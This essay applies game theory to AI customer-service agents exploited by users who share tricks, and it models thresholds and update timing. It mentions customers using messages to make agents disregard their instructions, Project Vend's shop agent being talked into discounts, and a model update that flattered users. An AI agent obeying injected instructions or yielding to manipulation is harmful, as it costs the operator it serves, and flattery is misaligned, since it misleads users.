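# Generous AI agents and the spread of exploit techniques among their users

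## What generosity, exploitation and frequency dependence mean here

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can act as well as answer. In customer service it can look up an order, issue a refund or apply a discount code, and it often has to decide on the customer's word alone. How generous to be is an old question for shops and in game theory, where researchers have asked since the 1950s when it is worth cooperating with someone who may not return the favour. But a single AI agent may deal with every customer of a company in much the same way, so a trick that works once will probably work again for anyone who hears of it.

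Suppose an online shop sells a $20 item and earns $3 on each sale. Its agent refunds any claim of $20 or less without asking for a photograph or the item back. A thousand customers buy one each, earning the shop $3,000 before refunds. If one of them lies about a broken parcel, the shop loses only $20, while every customer whose parcel really did break gets the money back in a minute and may shop there again. If 200 of them lie, their refunds cost the shop $4,000, leaving it $1,000 down before it pays any honest claims.

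A concession is something an agent grants beyond what it must, such as a discount, refund, credit or free item. A refund that the shop's own terms require is not a concession, though waiving the required proof may be. The agent's rule is a generous strategy, meaning it sometimes cooperates with, or gives to, a partner who has not earned it. The customer who falsely reports a broken parcel is an exploiter, someone who takes concessions by deception or manipulation. The customer's lie is an exploit technique if it is a repeatable way of getting an unearned concession that one person can teach another.

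A customer exploits the agent by inventing a rival quote, falsely claiming to be a manager, or writing a message to make the model disregard its instructions. Many customers cost the shop money without doing any of this. Some ask repeatedly for a refund the shop owes, and others haggle by asking whether there is a discount or by threatening to buy elsewhere and meaning it. These cases are hard to tell apart in the shop's ledger, because a true claim and a false one both appear as a $20 refund. Total concessions therefore do not measure exploitation. If discounts jump after a post spreads online, users may have learned only that the agent grants polite requests. That could cost the shop just as much, but checking for lies would not prevent it.

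Frequency dependence means that the success of a strategy depends on how common it and its rivals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female can, and this advantage disappears as males become common. The shop's threshold share is the share of exploiters above which generosity does worse than strictness. With the figures above, the generous shop starts losing money at 15 percent exploiters, but the threshold is lower if a strict shop would still be making money at that share.

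### The prisoner's dilemma and four simple strategies

Most of the theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The standard payoffs to one player are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

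A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The same is true of any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S.

A shop fits the prisoner's dilemma only loosely. It usually gains little by turning away an honest customer, so its own T may be no higher than its R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) covers this lopsided case. The shop will still expect cheating and refuse if the customer does better by cheating whatever the shop does, the shop would rather refuse a cheat than pay one, and the shop knows how the customer ranks the outcomes. Both sides then end up with less than honest dealing would have given them.

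The single-round game also has no threshold. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population that meets at random. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, so the defector earns 1 + x more whatever the mix. Although payoffs depend on frequency, generosity loses even when exploiters are rare. If a generous shop can come out ahead while few customers cheat, the reason must lie outside this game. Possible reasons include repetition and the cost of strictness, such as staff time and the loss of honest customers.

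In the repeated game, the same two players meet again after each round with some fixed probability, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. When that probability is high, a player who defects now risks losing the other player's cooperation in later rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that this is why people tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. As the probability approaches zero, the game becomes more like the single-round version. A user who opens a new account after every false claim creates roughly this situation for a shop agent, because the agent doesn't recognize the user from earlier claims.

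Always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat are common strategies for the repeated game. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined. In a close replication about twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. How well each strategy does depends on which other strategies are being played, which is another example of frequency dependence.

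Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If both players use it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional errors, the average payoff drops from 3 to 2.25, which is what two players choosing at random would get. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even a tiny error rate lowers payoffs this much, and that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation.

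Generous tit for tat, the fourth strategy, builds on that result. It always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes answers defection with cooperation too. Molander's formula sets the probability of forgiving a defection at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three. In the shop, a true claim that looks false is the equivalent of an accident, and an agent that rejects every doubtful claim will turn away some honest people.

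Some of this literature uses "generous" in a narrower sense. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply it to strategies that reward cooperation, punish defection only mildly, and accept a lower score than the opponent whenever cooperation breaks down. They found that these strategies do very well in all but the smallest populations, which suggests that this kind of generosity need not be ruinous. The finding may not apply to an agent that refunds every small claim and keeps no record of who made it, because that agent does not punish defection even mildly and is much closer to always cooperating.

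*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines two useful terms. A nice strategy is never the first to defect. A partner strategy is a nice strategy that can also sustain full cooperation, because the other player does best by always cooperating with it. Always cooperating is nice but not a partner strategy, since a player who always defects against it gets a payoff of 5 in every round.

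### Who changes, and how fast

In evolutionary game theory, strategies that earn more become more common. This can happen through cultural change, without births or deaths. Among users of an AI agent, a strategy spreads by copying, when someone sees that a friend or a stranger on a forum got a free item and tries the same thing. Payoff-biased copying means adopting what others do because it seems to get them better results.

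Modellers often write this as a probability. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) and *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), a person with payoff A who looks at someone with payoff B switches to that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(B − A))). The parameter β, called the intensity of selection, sets how strongly a difference in payoff drives copying. If B is one unit higher than A, the chance of switching is 52 percent when β is 0.1 and nearly 100 percent when β is 10. Booker and colleagues found that AI agents that help everyone do more for cooperation among humans when β is small, while agents that help only cooperators do more when β is large.

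When a shop agent gives away too much, its operator, the company that runs it, may notice the losses and change something. The agent itself does not evolve in this sense, because its losses do not leave it with fewer descendants.

Rewriting the prompt is quickest. The prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and an operator can edit it in minutes, but the edit helps only as far as the model follows it. Permissions are about as quick to change and much harder to get around. If the payment system rejects any refund above $10, or holds an account's third refund until a human approves it, a user can't get past the limit by persuading the model. Filters are separate programs that screen incoming messages or outgoing actions. A simple one might take an afternoon to build, but a trained one needs examples of the trick, which someone has to collect. Moving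 to a different model version requires a rollout and ought to require testing. Retraining is slowest, and a shop that rents its model may have to wait for the developer to do it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) illustrates both ends of this range. It describes an update that made ChatGPT's model flatter people. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday in April 2025 and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By contrast, the company had made only five major updates to that model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each involving a new round of training.

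A refund trick would probably be harder to deal with than OpenAI's flattery problem. A shop whose agent has always fallen for the trick has no better version to go back to, as OpenAI did. Flattery was also visible to everyone who used the product, whereas people who profit from a false claim have a reason to hide it from the company. The update lag, the time from a technique's first use to the change that stops it working, includes the time before anyone in charge knows about the problem.

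An operator can also respond to exploitation without stopping it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that staff kept talking into discounts. Anthropic and its partner moved the agent to newer model versions, rewrote its instructions, gave it better tools and fixed procedures, and put a second AI agent over it as manager. They did not train a model for the job or add new filters against manipulation. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic adds that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall in discounts the updates caused, and counting discounts alone would overstate their success.

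### The claim under test

The worry about generous agents combines three statements:

1. Generosity does worse than strictness once exploiters pass some share of users.
2. When users share a technique, the share of exploiters rises past that point.
3. The operator's updates come too late to prevent it.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar claim, warning that if rules make AI systems cooperate with each individual user, "their exploitation may become the rule". The warning draws on laboratory work such as *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which found that people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one but take advantage of it more. This is evidence that people are willing to exploit AI, but the experiments cannot show whether a trick would spread between people, because participants made single decisions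 in one-shot games.

Game theory is most relevant to whether a threshold exists and what moves it. It cannot locate the threshold for a particular business. Better evidence for that comes from what happened to real agents and to China's shopping platforms, which adopted a generous refund rule and later withdrew it.

The sources on sharing are models of copying, experiments on whether people imitate profitable cheating, and records from the forums and chat groups where people teach and sell refund tricks. Some people who know how to cheat a shop will not do it, so a technique can reach everybody without everybody using it. The ceiling share is the largest share of users who would use a technique if all of them knew it. If the ceiling share is below the threshold, sharing alone cannot make a generous agent fail.

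The evidence on timing comes from measurements of how long a trick keeps working after it becomes public, and from companies' own accounts of what they changed and when. The copying models can't be used to test whether a real operator would catch up, because both assume an endless update lag. Song and colleagues let their human players learn while the AI agents keep the same strategy forever, and Booker and colleagues also give their AI agents a fixed rule.

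## Game theory: how many exploiters a generous strategy can survive

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma only multiplies a defector's lead over a player who always cooperates. Over ten rounds with the payoffs used above (5, 3, 1 and 0), that lead is 10 + 10x, where x is the share of cooperators. It is largest when almost everyone cooperates, so exploiters gain most from this kind of generosity when they are rare.

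In this game, the threshold share for unconditional generosity is zero. Only a strategy that responds to the other player's moves can have a higher threshold.

### Thresholds over ten rounds

Tit for tat and generous tit for tat both respond to the other player. The table shows what each strategy earns over ten rounds if generous tit for tat forgives one defection in three.

| Strategy | Earns against itself | Earns against always defect | Always defect earns against it |
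| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Generous tit for tat | 30 | 6 | 26 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Against a defector over ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine, so it scores 0 + 9 = 9 points and the defector scores 5 + 9 = 14. Generous tit for tat also cooperates in the first round, but then cooperates with probability 1/3 in each of the other nine. It averages 2/3 of a point in each of those nine rounds, for a total of 6. The defector averages 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/3 points in each of them, for a total of 26 including the 5 from the first round.

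Let x now be the share of tit for tat players in a population where everyone else always defects. The average payoff is 9 + 21x for a tit for tat player and 10 + 4x for a defector, and these are equal when x is 1/17. For generous tit for tat, the averages are 6 + 24x and 10 + 16x, which are equal when x is 1/2. The threshold share of exploiters is therefore 16/17, or about 94 percent, for tit for tat and 50 percent for generous tit for tat. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, call the value of x at which the payoffs are equal an invasion barrier, because a strategy that starts below it dies out in a very large population.

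The two barriers differ so much because forgiveness reduces the gain from meeting a reciprocating partner and increases the loss from meeting a defector. Against a tit for tat player, another tit for tat player earns 30 points and a defector earns 14, a gain of 16 for reciprocating. Against a defector, tit for tat earns 9 where a second defector would earn 10, a loss of 1, so the gain from one reciprocating partner offsets the losses from sixteen defectors. With forgiveness, the gain shrinks to 4 points (30 against 26) and the loss grows to 4 (6 against 10), so each exploiter cancels the gain from one honest partner.

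The same calculation works for other levels of forgiveness. A player who forgives 10 percent of defections can survive in a population of up to 87 percent exploiters, but one who forgives 40 percent can survive only up to 26 percent. A player who forgives more than 4/9 of defections, or about 44 percent, cannot withstand any share of exploiters, because always defecting then earns more than 30 against a forgiving player.

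The number of rounds matters too. Tit for tat's barrier is 1/(2n − 3) for n rounds, so it never gets ahead of always defect in a two-round game and needs a third of the population in a three-round game. Generous tit for tat needs more than four rounds to have any chance, and it can never survive more than two thirds exploiters, however long the game lasts. These figures also hold if n is the average number of rounds and nobody knows which round will be the last. That reading is more sensible, since a player who knows a round is the last has nothing to lose by defecting in it.

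A customer and a shop usually take turns instead of acting at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) simulated such games and found that players who cooperated often used a strategy like generous tit for tat, but that cooperation was unlikely to evolve when interactions lasted fewer than about ten rounds. Few customers ask a shop for ten refunds, but ordinary purchases might also count as rounds if the agent can see them.

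Punishment from outside the game can make up for some of this. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) derives the tipping point between tit for tat and unconditional defection when an outsider penalises defectors. Each increase in the penalty moves the tipping point much less than the one before.

### How much forgiveness is safe

These figures favor never forgiving a defection. Forgiveness becomes useful when there is noise, meaning occasional errors that set two tit for tat players retaliating against each other. If both forgive one defection in three, an accidental defection leads on average to only two more before one of them forgives. Molander showed that players who forgive in this way approach the full cooperative payoff of 3 per round as errors become rare.

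Noise is the reason to forgive, but Molander's limit on forgiveness depends only on the payoffs. The limit is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/3, which are the forgiveness rates above which two different ways of cheating earn more than honest play. In a long game, someone who always defects against a player with forgiveness rate q earns 1 + 4q per round, which exceeds the honest payoff of 3 when q is above 1/2.

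Keeping q at or below 1/3 removes the incentive to cheat once and then go back to cooperating. A single defection gains the cheater 5 − 3 = 2 points. In the next round, the cheater cooperates and the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the cheater loses 3 points. The expected loss is therefore 3(1 − q), which is less than the gain of 2 when q is more than 1/3.

Against a player who forgives 40 percent of defections, someone who always defects would average 2.6 points per round, less than an honest partner, but someone who defected every other round would average 3.1, which is more. An agent that catches blatant, repeated cheating may therefore still lose steadily to customers who lie about every second order.

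The formula also assumes a long game. If the chance of another round is 0.9, which makes ten rounds on average, one time in ten the game ends before a cheat can be punished, and the limit on the forgiveness rate drops to about 26 percent. Generous tit for tat, which usually forgives one defection in three, is then slightly too generous, even though it still beats always defect when it makes up more than half of a population of the two strategies.

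Forgiveness is good advice only while errors are fairly uncommon. As the error rate approaches one half, the other player's moves carry almost no information, and the best reply to a random player is to defect every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament in which one move in ten went wrong. Tit for tat came sixth out of 21. A more forgiving program beat it, but so did two programs that used their opponent's past moves to estimate how responsive it was. This is a reason for a shop to check a customer's whole history before deciding whether to believe the latest claim.

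In these models, errors are accidents that neither side controls. But a customer who falsely reports a broken parcel is faking an accident, and can do so as often as the agent will forgive it.

### Why generous populations do not stay generous

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested forgiveness by simulating a population of players who cooperated with one probability after the other player cooperated and another after a defection. No response was ever completely certain, which allowed for errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most runs ended with everyone defecting. When the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit for tat, the exploiters first grew by taking advantage of unconditional cooperators, then began to decline as those cooperators became scarce. Tit for tat grew in their place, and the strategy closest to generous tit for tat later replaced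 it. Evolution then stopped, and any other strategy introduced at 1 percent of the population vanished.

Generous tit for tat could hardly have done this alone. Nowak and colleagues found that, in a large population where payoffs affect success only slightly, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than chance alone would predict if its invasion barrier is below 1/3. Tit for tat's barrier is 1/17, but generous tit for tat's is 1/2. Playing more rounds would not lower it enough, because a version that forgives one defection in three always has a barrier of at least 1/3.

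*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005) later found that cooperation need not last. In a finite population with three strategies, the most common strategy shifted from always defect to tit for tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. Adding the generous stage from the 1992 simulations gives a fuller cycle. Tit for tat replaces always defect, and generous tit for tat then replaces tit for tat because it loses less to retaliation after accidental defections. With no defectors around, always cooperate earns almost exactly as much as generous tit for tat, so chance alone can make it common, and eventually defectors do well again.

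With the payoffs above, a lone defector earns 26 from each generous tit for tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 30. The defector therefore earns more than the others once unconditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population. If the remaining players used strict tit for tat instead, that threshold would be four ninths.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that the 2005 model slightly reduced tit for tat's payoff to account for its complexity. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperation therefore has a real advantage and doesn't depend on luck alone to spread. The same could easily happen in a shop. If checking photographs costs money and almost nobody has lied for a year, the operator saves money by dropping the check, and the next person to make a false claim gets paid.

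García and Traulsen are more doubtful about how much cooperation such models predict. In a population of 20 where players can only always cooperate, always defect or play tit for tat, two of the three strategies are cooperative. When they added every other strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved, but noticeably less often. Nowak and Sigmund revised their own conclusion in 1993, when they let players also respond to their own last move. About 90 percent of those runs reached steady cooperation, but tit for tat and its generous version accounted for less than a tenth of them. Most of the rest settled on win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

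Which strategy lasts also depends on how much a player gives up to cooperate. In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) studied a game where a player who helps gives up less than the other player gains. Evolution stayed mostly near either always defect or generous tit for tat. With very little random change, generous tit for tat was the more successful of the two when the helper gave up less than about 22 percent of what the other player gained. A cash refund costs the shop as much as the customer receives, whereas a free download costs it almost nothing. If the result carries over at all, it favours being more generous with downloads than with refunds.

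### Strategies that fix the relation between payoffs

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let a player enforce a linear relation between both players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The player can make the two payoffs rise and fall together and choose how much one changes with the other, but cannot set both.

Stewart and Plotkin worked with the same kind of helping game. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, so each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An extortionate strategy uses the mutual-defection score of 0 as its baseline. With a slope of 0.6, the opponent's average score is always 0.6 times the extortioner's, so the opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by more.

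A generous strategy ties the two players' scores together by how far each falls below 2, the payoff per round when both cooperate. With the same slope, the opponent's shortfall is only 0.6 times the generous player's. Someone who always defects against this strategy averages 0.67 per round, while the generous player averages −0.22, because it still helps in two rounds out of nine. The exploiter outscores the generous player but would have earned three times as much by cooperating.

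Generous tit for tat at Molander's limit is the extreme case, with a slope of zero. Its opponent gets 2 per round whether it cooperates or defects, so cooperating has no advantage. A strategy is robust if no newcomer has better than chance odds of replacing it. Stewart and Plotkin found that neither this extreme case nor ordinary tit for tat, which has a slope of 1, is robust. Generous strategies are robust when the slope is below 1 and at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where N is the size of the population. No slope qualifies when N is 2. The minimum is 0.58 for ten players and approaches one half as the population grows. For a generous strategy to be robust, then, an exploiter has to bear a loss at least about half as large as the one it causes.

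For very large populations, their condition requires the generous strategy to earn at least as much as any rival that makes up one third of the population. Generous strategies can withstand a much larger share of simple defectors, and the one with slope 0.6 stays ahead until defectors make up six sevenths of the population. When Stewart and Plotkin let strategies with a memory of one round evolve freely, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. The proofs assume weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly influence which strategies are copied.

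Extortion does badly in large populations because extortioners get nothing from each other, while generous players prosper together. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) make a related distinction between partners, which do well in large populations, and rivals, which never let the other player come out ahead and do well in single matches. They also find strategies that are both, so a player can cooperate without giving up all protection.

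The result changes when many people play in the same round. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2021) uses a game in which players may pay into a pool that grows in value and is shared by everyone, including those who paid nothing. In groups of two, three or five, generous strategies displaced the strategy of always defecting if the population was large enough. In groups of ten, generous strategies died out at every population size from 10 to 1,000, and extortioners prevailed over unconditional cooperators. Among the generous strategies, those with limited generosity did best.

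The finding about large groups concerns many players in one game, whereas a shop with a million customers is mostly playing a million separate two-player games. The finding applies better to a shared discount code, or to an operator that cannot tell who is cheating and tightens the rules for everyone. This punishes honest customers along with the exploiters, much as a player in a group of ten cannot withhold money from one defector without withholding it from everyone else.

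### When exploiters have to stay rare

The share of exploiters that a cooperative strategy can survive varies widely. Unconditional cooperation loses to a single defector. Over ten rounds, tit for tat does better than defectors even when they make up 94 percent of the population. Generous tit for tat survives until defectors make up half the population. Strategies close to the limit of forgiveness survive only while exploiters are rare, as does win-stay lose-shift, which falls to unconditional defectors once they exceed 10 percent.

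These shares assume exploiters who always defect, but real exploiters can choose cleverer strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak that no strategy can resist every invading group as large as itself. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate come close to this limit when the players are almost certain to meet again. The best guaranteed threshold share against exploiters who may use any strategy is therefore about 50 percent, and tit for tat's 94 percent applies only to those who always defect.

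A single agent serving many users violates several assumptions behind these numbers. In the models, everyone meets everyone, and a player might be generous in one match and face a generous partner in the next. A shop's customers deal with the agent and hardly ever with each other. Whether a customer gains by cheating therefore depends on the agent's rule, not on how many other customers cheat. If the agent plays tit for tat, a customer who always cheats scores 14 instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating, even when everyone else is cheating too. If the agent grants every request, the cheater scores 50 instead of 30, however many others cheat. The exploiters in the 1992 simulations declined because they ran out of victims. An agent whose rule never changes remains available to every exploiter, so its operator has to make any correction.

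The operator still has a threshold of its own. Suppose honest customers play tit for tat towards the shop, taking their business elsewhere for a while if it treats them badly. An agent using generous tit for tat then earns 30 from each honest customer and 6 from each exploiter, while an agent that always refuses earns 14 and 10. The generous agent earns more until exploiters make up 80 percent of customers. This is higher than the 50 percent above because honest customers need not forgive a strict agent as readily as the generous agent forgives them.

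Sharing also lets many exploiters arrive at once. Stewart and Plotkin's test introduces one newcomer, whose strategy spreads only if it succeeds, whereas a large part of an AI agent's user base could learn the same trick from a popular post within a week. The trick may also be a move that the game-theoretic model doesn't include. For example, a message that makes an AI agent disregard its instructions is hard to describe as either cooperating or defecting. García and Traulsen warn that cooperation that is stable against one set of strategies can break down when someone uses a strategy outside that set. They mention commercial AI agents as a case where people may never learn enough about the algorithms to list the possible strategies.

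The two sides may not adapt in the same way either. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) let two kinds of learner adjust to each other. One could respond to both players' last moves, and the other only to its opponent's. The better-informed learner usually became the more generous and ended up exploited. Models with a single population cannot produce a lasting inequality like this, because everyone in them draws on the same strategies.

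The most damaging failure is probably the failure to recognize a returning exploiter. Every strategy with a positive threshold share depends on knowing what the other player did before. Without that knowledge, a player can only cooperate or defect unconditionally. If an exploiter opens a new account after each false claim, an agent playing tit for tat treats all ten claims as first rounds and cooperates each time. The exploiter collects 50 and the agent gets nothing. If honest customers still play tit for tat, this agent earns more than one that always refuses until exploiters exceed 8/13 of customers, or about 62 percent. But each customer who learns the trick can now get 50 instead of 30, however many others are using it, so nothing in the game keeps the share of exploiters below 62 percent. If the share does stay below that level, either the ceiling share is lower because enough people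 will not cheat even when they know how, or the operator has closed the loophole in time.

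## Models of users who copy each other faster than the agent is updated

If nothing in the game keeps exploiters rare, the operator needs to know how many it can afford and how soon there could be that many. Let g be the extra profit that a generous rule earns from each honest user compared with a strict rule, through saved staff time and customers who come back. Let c be the extra loss on each exploiter. When x is the share of exploiters, generosity earns g(1 − x) − cx more per user than strictness, so it pays as long as

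x < g/(g + c)

which is the operator's threshold share. The thresholds of 80 and 62 percent calculated above for ten-round games follow the same formula, with g at 16 points and c at 4 and 10 points respectively.

The threshold is probably much lower when measured in dollars, because a false claim can cost the whole price of an item, while an easy refund earns only a little goodwill. With invented values of g = $2 gained per honest user and c = $30 lost per exploiter, each exploiter cancels the gain from fifteen honest users, so generosity pays until exploiters reach 2/32, or 6.25 percent, of users.

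### How much the date of a fix matters

Suppose 0.1 percent of users exploit the agent on the first day, their share doubles every three days at first, and the ceiling share is 20 percent. The usual model for this kind of spread is the logistic curve, which flattens as exploiters run out of people to recruit:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K/(1 + A e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling share of 0.2, r is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231 per day, and A is K/0.001 − 1, or 199.

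Payoff-biased copying produces exactly this curve if cheating always gains a user the same amount G, as it does while the agent's rule stays the same. Suppose each user who would be willing to cheat compares results with another such user n times a day. Under the switching rule given earlier, the chance that an honest user copies an exploiter exceeds the chance of the reverse by tanh(βG/2), so r = n tanh(βG/2). If people respond strongly to money, r is close to n, and one comparison every four days or so is enough to double the number of exploiters in three days. If βG is only 0.1, the same doubling takes more than four comparisons a day. Which case is more realistic depends on how readily people copy profitable cheating, which experimenters can measure.

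Exploiters reach the threshold when K/(1 + A e^(−rt)) = 0.0625. Solving for t gives ln(199/2.2)/0.231, or about 19.5 days.

Now suppose the shop has 1,000 users a day and the operator fixes the problem on day T. Up to then, generosity has earned this much more than strictness:

1,000 ∫₀ᵀ [g − (g + c) x(t)] dt = 1,000 [gT − (g + c)(K/r) ln((A + e^(rT))/(A + 1))]

| Day of the fix | Exploiters on that day | Total gain or loss from generosity |
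| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 2.3% | +$24,800 |
| 20 | 6.8% | +$28,700 |
| 30 | 16.7% | +$9,800 |
| 45 | 19.9% | −$51,400 |
| 60 | 20.0% | −$117,200 |

The operator ends up about $25,000 ahead if the fix comes on day 14, but about $117,000 behind if it comes on day 60. Its running total peaks when exploiters pass the threshold, and the losses don't cancel the earlier gains until about day 33. An operator that looks only at this total would therefore notice the problem almost two weeks late, when the shop is losing nearly $4,000 a day.

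How much time the operator has depends heavily on how fast the trick spreads. Exploiters would pass the threshold in 6.5 days if their number doubled every day, and in 78 days if it doubled every twelve days. The number of people who know the trick at the start matters much less, since cutting it to a tenth gives the operator only ten more days.

The next trick could start with many more users, since people who used the first one may still be following the same forum. If 2 percent of users try a new technique on its first day, exploiters pass the threshold after six days, and the operator's earlier gains are gone soon after day 11. An operator that always takes two weeks to update the agent would make money during the first trick but lose money during the second.

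If the ceiling share is 5 percent, exploiters never reach the break-even share of 6.25 percent, and the generous rule keeps out-earning the strict one even without a fix. Once everyone who would use the trick is using it, the generous rule still earns $2 − $32 × 0.05 = $0.40 more per user than the strict one, or $400 more a day. By day 60 the operator is about $51,000 ahead. A fix would still be worthwhile, since without exploiters the generous rule would earn $2,000 a day more than the strict one.

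The operator can also keep the threshold above the ceiling by limiting how much each exploiter can take. If the ceiling is 20 percent and g is still $2, the agent can stay generous indefinitely as long as each exploiter costs less than $8. This favors a refund cap that the model cannot override, provided the cap doesn't annoy honest users so much that g falls too.

A ceiling may rise, though. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, discuss a model of welfare benefits by Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull in which people mind living on benefits less when more of the population does so. If false refund claims work in the same way, some people who would refuse to make one today will change their minds once it seems normal. A rise of only 1.25 percentage points would bring a ceiling of 5 percent up to a threshold of 6.25 percent.

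### When users and operator both keep adapting

The calculation so far ends with the fix, but in practice users may look for a new exploit, and an operator that sees few false claims may relax its rules again. Game theorists study this as an inspection game between a possible cheat and a checker, in which no pair of fixed choices is stable. If nobody checks, people gain by cheating, and once enough of them cheat, checking becomes worthwhile. When everyone is checked, people no longer gain by cheating, and once nobody cheats, the checks are a waste of money.

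Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model this with two populations, citizens and inspectors, whose members copy whoever in their own population is doing better. In very large populations this leads to the replicator equations, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its advantage over the alternative. To apply them to a shop, let y be the share of users whom the operator treats strictly. An exploiter gains a when the agent is generous and a − p when it is strict, where p is larger than a. Strictness saves c on an exploiter and costs g on an honest user, so its average advantage is cx − g(1 − x), or (g + c)x − g. With a ceiling share K added, the equations are

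dx/dt = u x(1 − x/K)(a − py)

dy/dt = v y(1 − y)((g + c)x − g)

where u and v are the speeds at which users and the operator learn. If the agent is never strict, the first equation is the logistic curve again, with r = ua.

When K is above the threshold, the two shares go round in a closed cycle. Exploiters increase while the agent is lenient, the operator then becomes stricter, exploiters decline, and the operator relaxes. The average over a cycle follows from dividing the second equation by y(1 − y), which gives

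d/dt ln(y/(1 − y)) = v((g + c)x − g)

After a full cycle y is back where it began, so the left side adds up to zero. The right side must too, so the average of x is g/(g + c). The same steps for the first equation give an average y of a/p. Neither result contains the speeds u and v.

The long-run average share of exploiters therefore equals the operator's threshold share, 6.25 percent in the example, whether the operator learns faster or more slowly than its users. *A dynamic that evolves toward a Nash equilibrium* (2022) credits Schuster and colleagues with proving a similar result for a related class of games in 1981. Ishikawa and Fontanari focus more on what they call the central paradox of law enforcement, which is that the penalty p doesn't affect the average amount of crime either. A harsher penalty only lets inspectors check less often.

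For small swings, the cycle's length is proportional to 1/√(uv), so an operator that learns four times as fast halves it. A slower operator generally makes the swings in x wider, but even an extremely fast one doesn't prevent them. Suppose exploiters start at 0.1 percent and spread as in the earlier example. The operator sees that generosity works better and almost entirely stops being strict. Exploiters pass 6.25 percent on about day 20, but strictness recovers only around day 33, when they have reached 18 percent.

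The operator's strictness, y, falls while generosity is profitable and rises while it is unprofitable, both in proportion to the operator's speed of adjustment, v. It returns to its starting level only when the losses have cancelled the gains. A faster operator has more strictness to recover because it dropped more of its checks. Over a whole cycle, the operator earns exactly as much as if it had treated the same users strictly throughout.

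In the replicator model, faster learning by the operator would not lower average exploitation, which is a serious problem for the claim that generous agents fail because users learn faster than operators. In the earlier calculation, however, the date of the fix decided whether generosity made or lost money. The results differ because the models cover different kinds of update. A fix that permanently closes a loophole is worth more the sooner it comes. But an operator that tightens its rules when losses rise and loosens them when losses fall will keep alternating between strict and loose rules, and alternating faster gains it nothing on average.

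Real operators do both, but the replicator equation is an odd description of a company, because under it a rule that nobody has used lately returns very slowly, whereas a shop can require photographs again overnight. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead let a large population of citizens copy each other while a single inspector, who can follow a policy, chooses how much to check. Suppose cheating stops paying when the agent is strict with half of all users, and the operator sets y, the share of users treated strictly, to twenty times the current share of exploiters. Exploiters then settle at 2.5 percent, and the operator earns $0.60 more per user than it would by always being strict. It does better than the cycling operator because it keeps checking even when checks don't pay for themselves that day. A long delay in the operator's response can bring the swings back.

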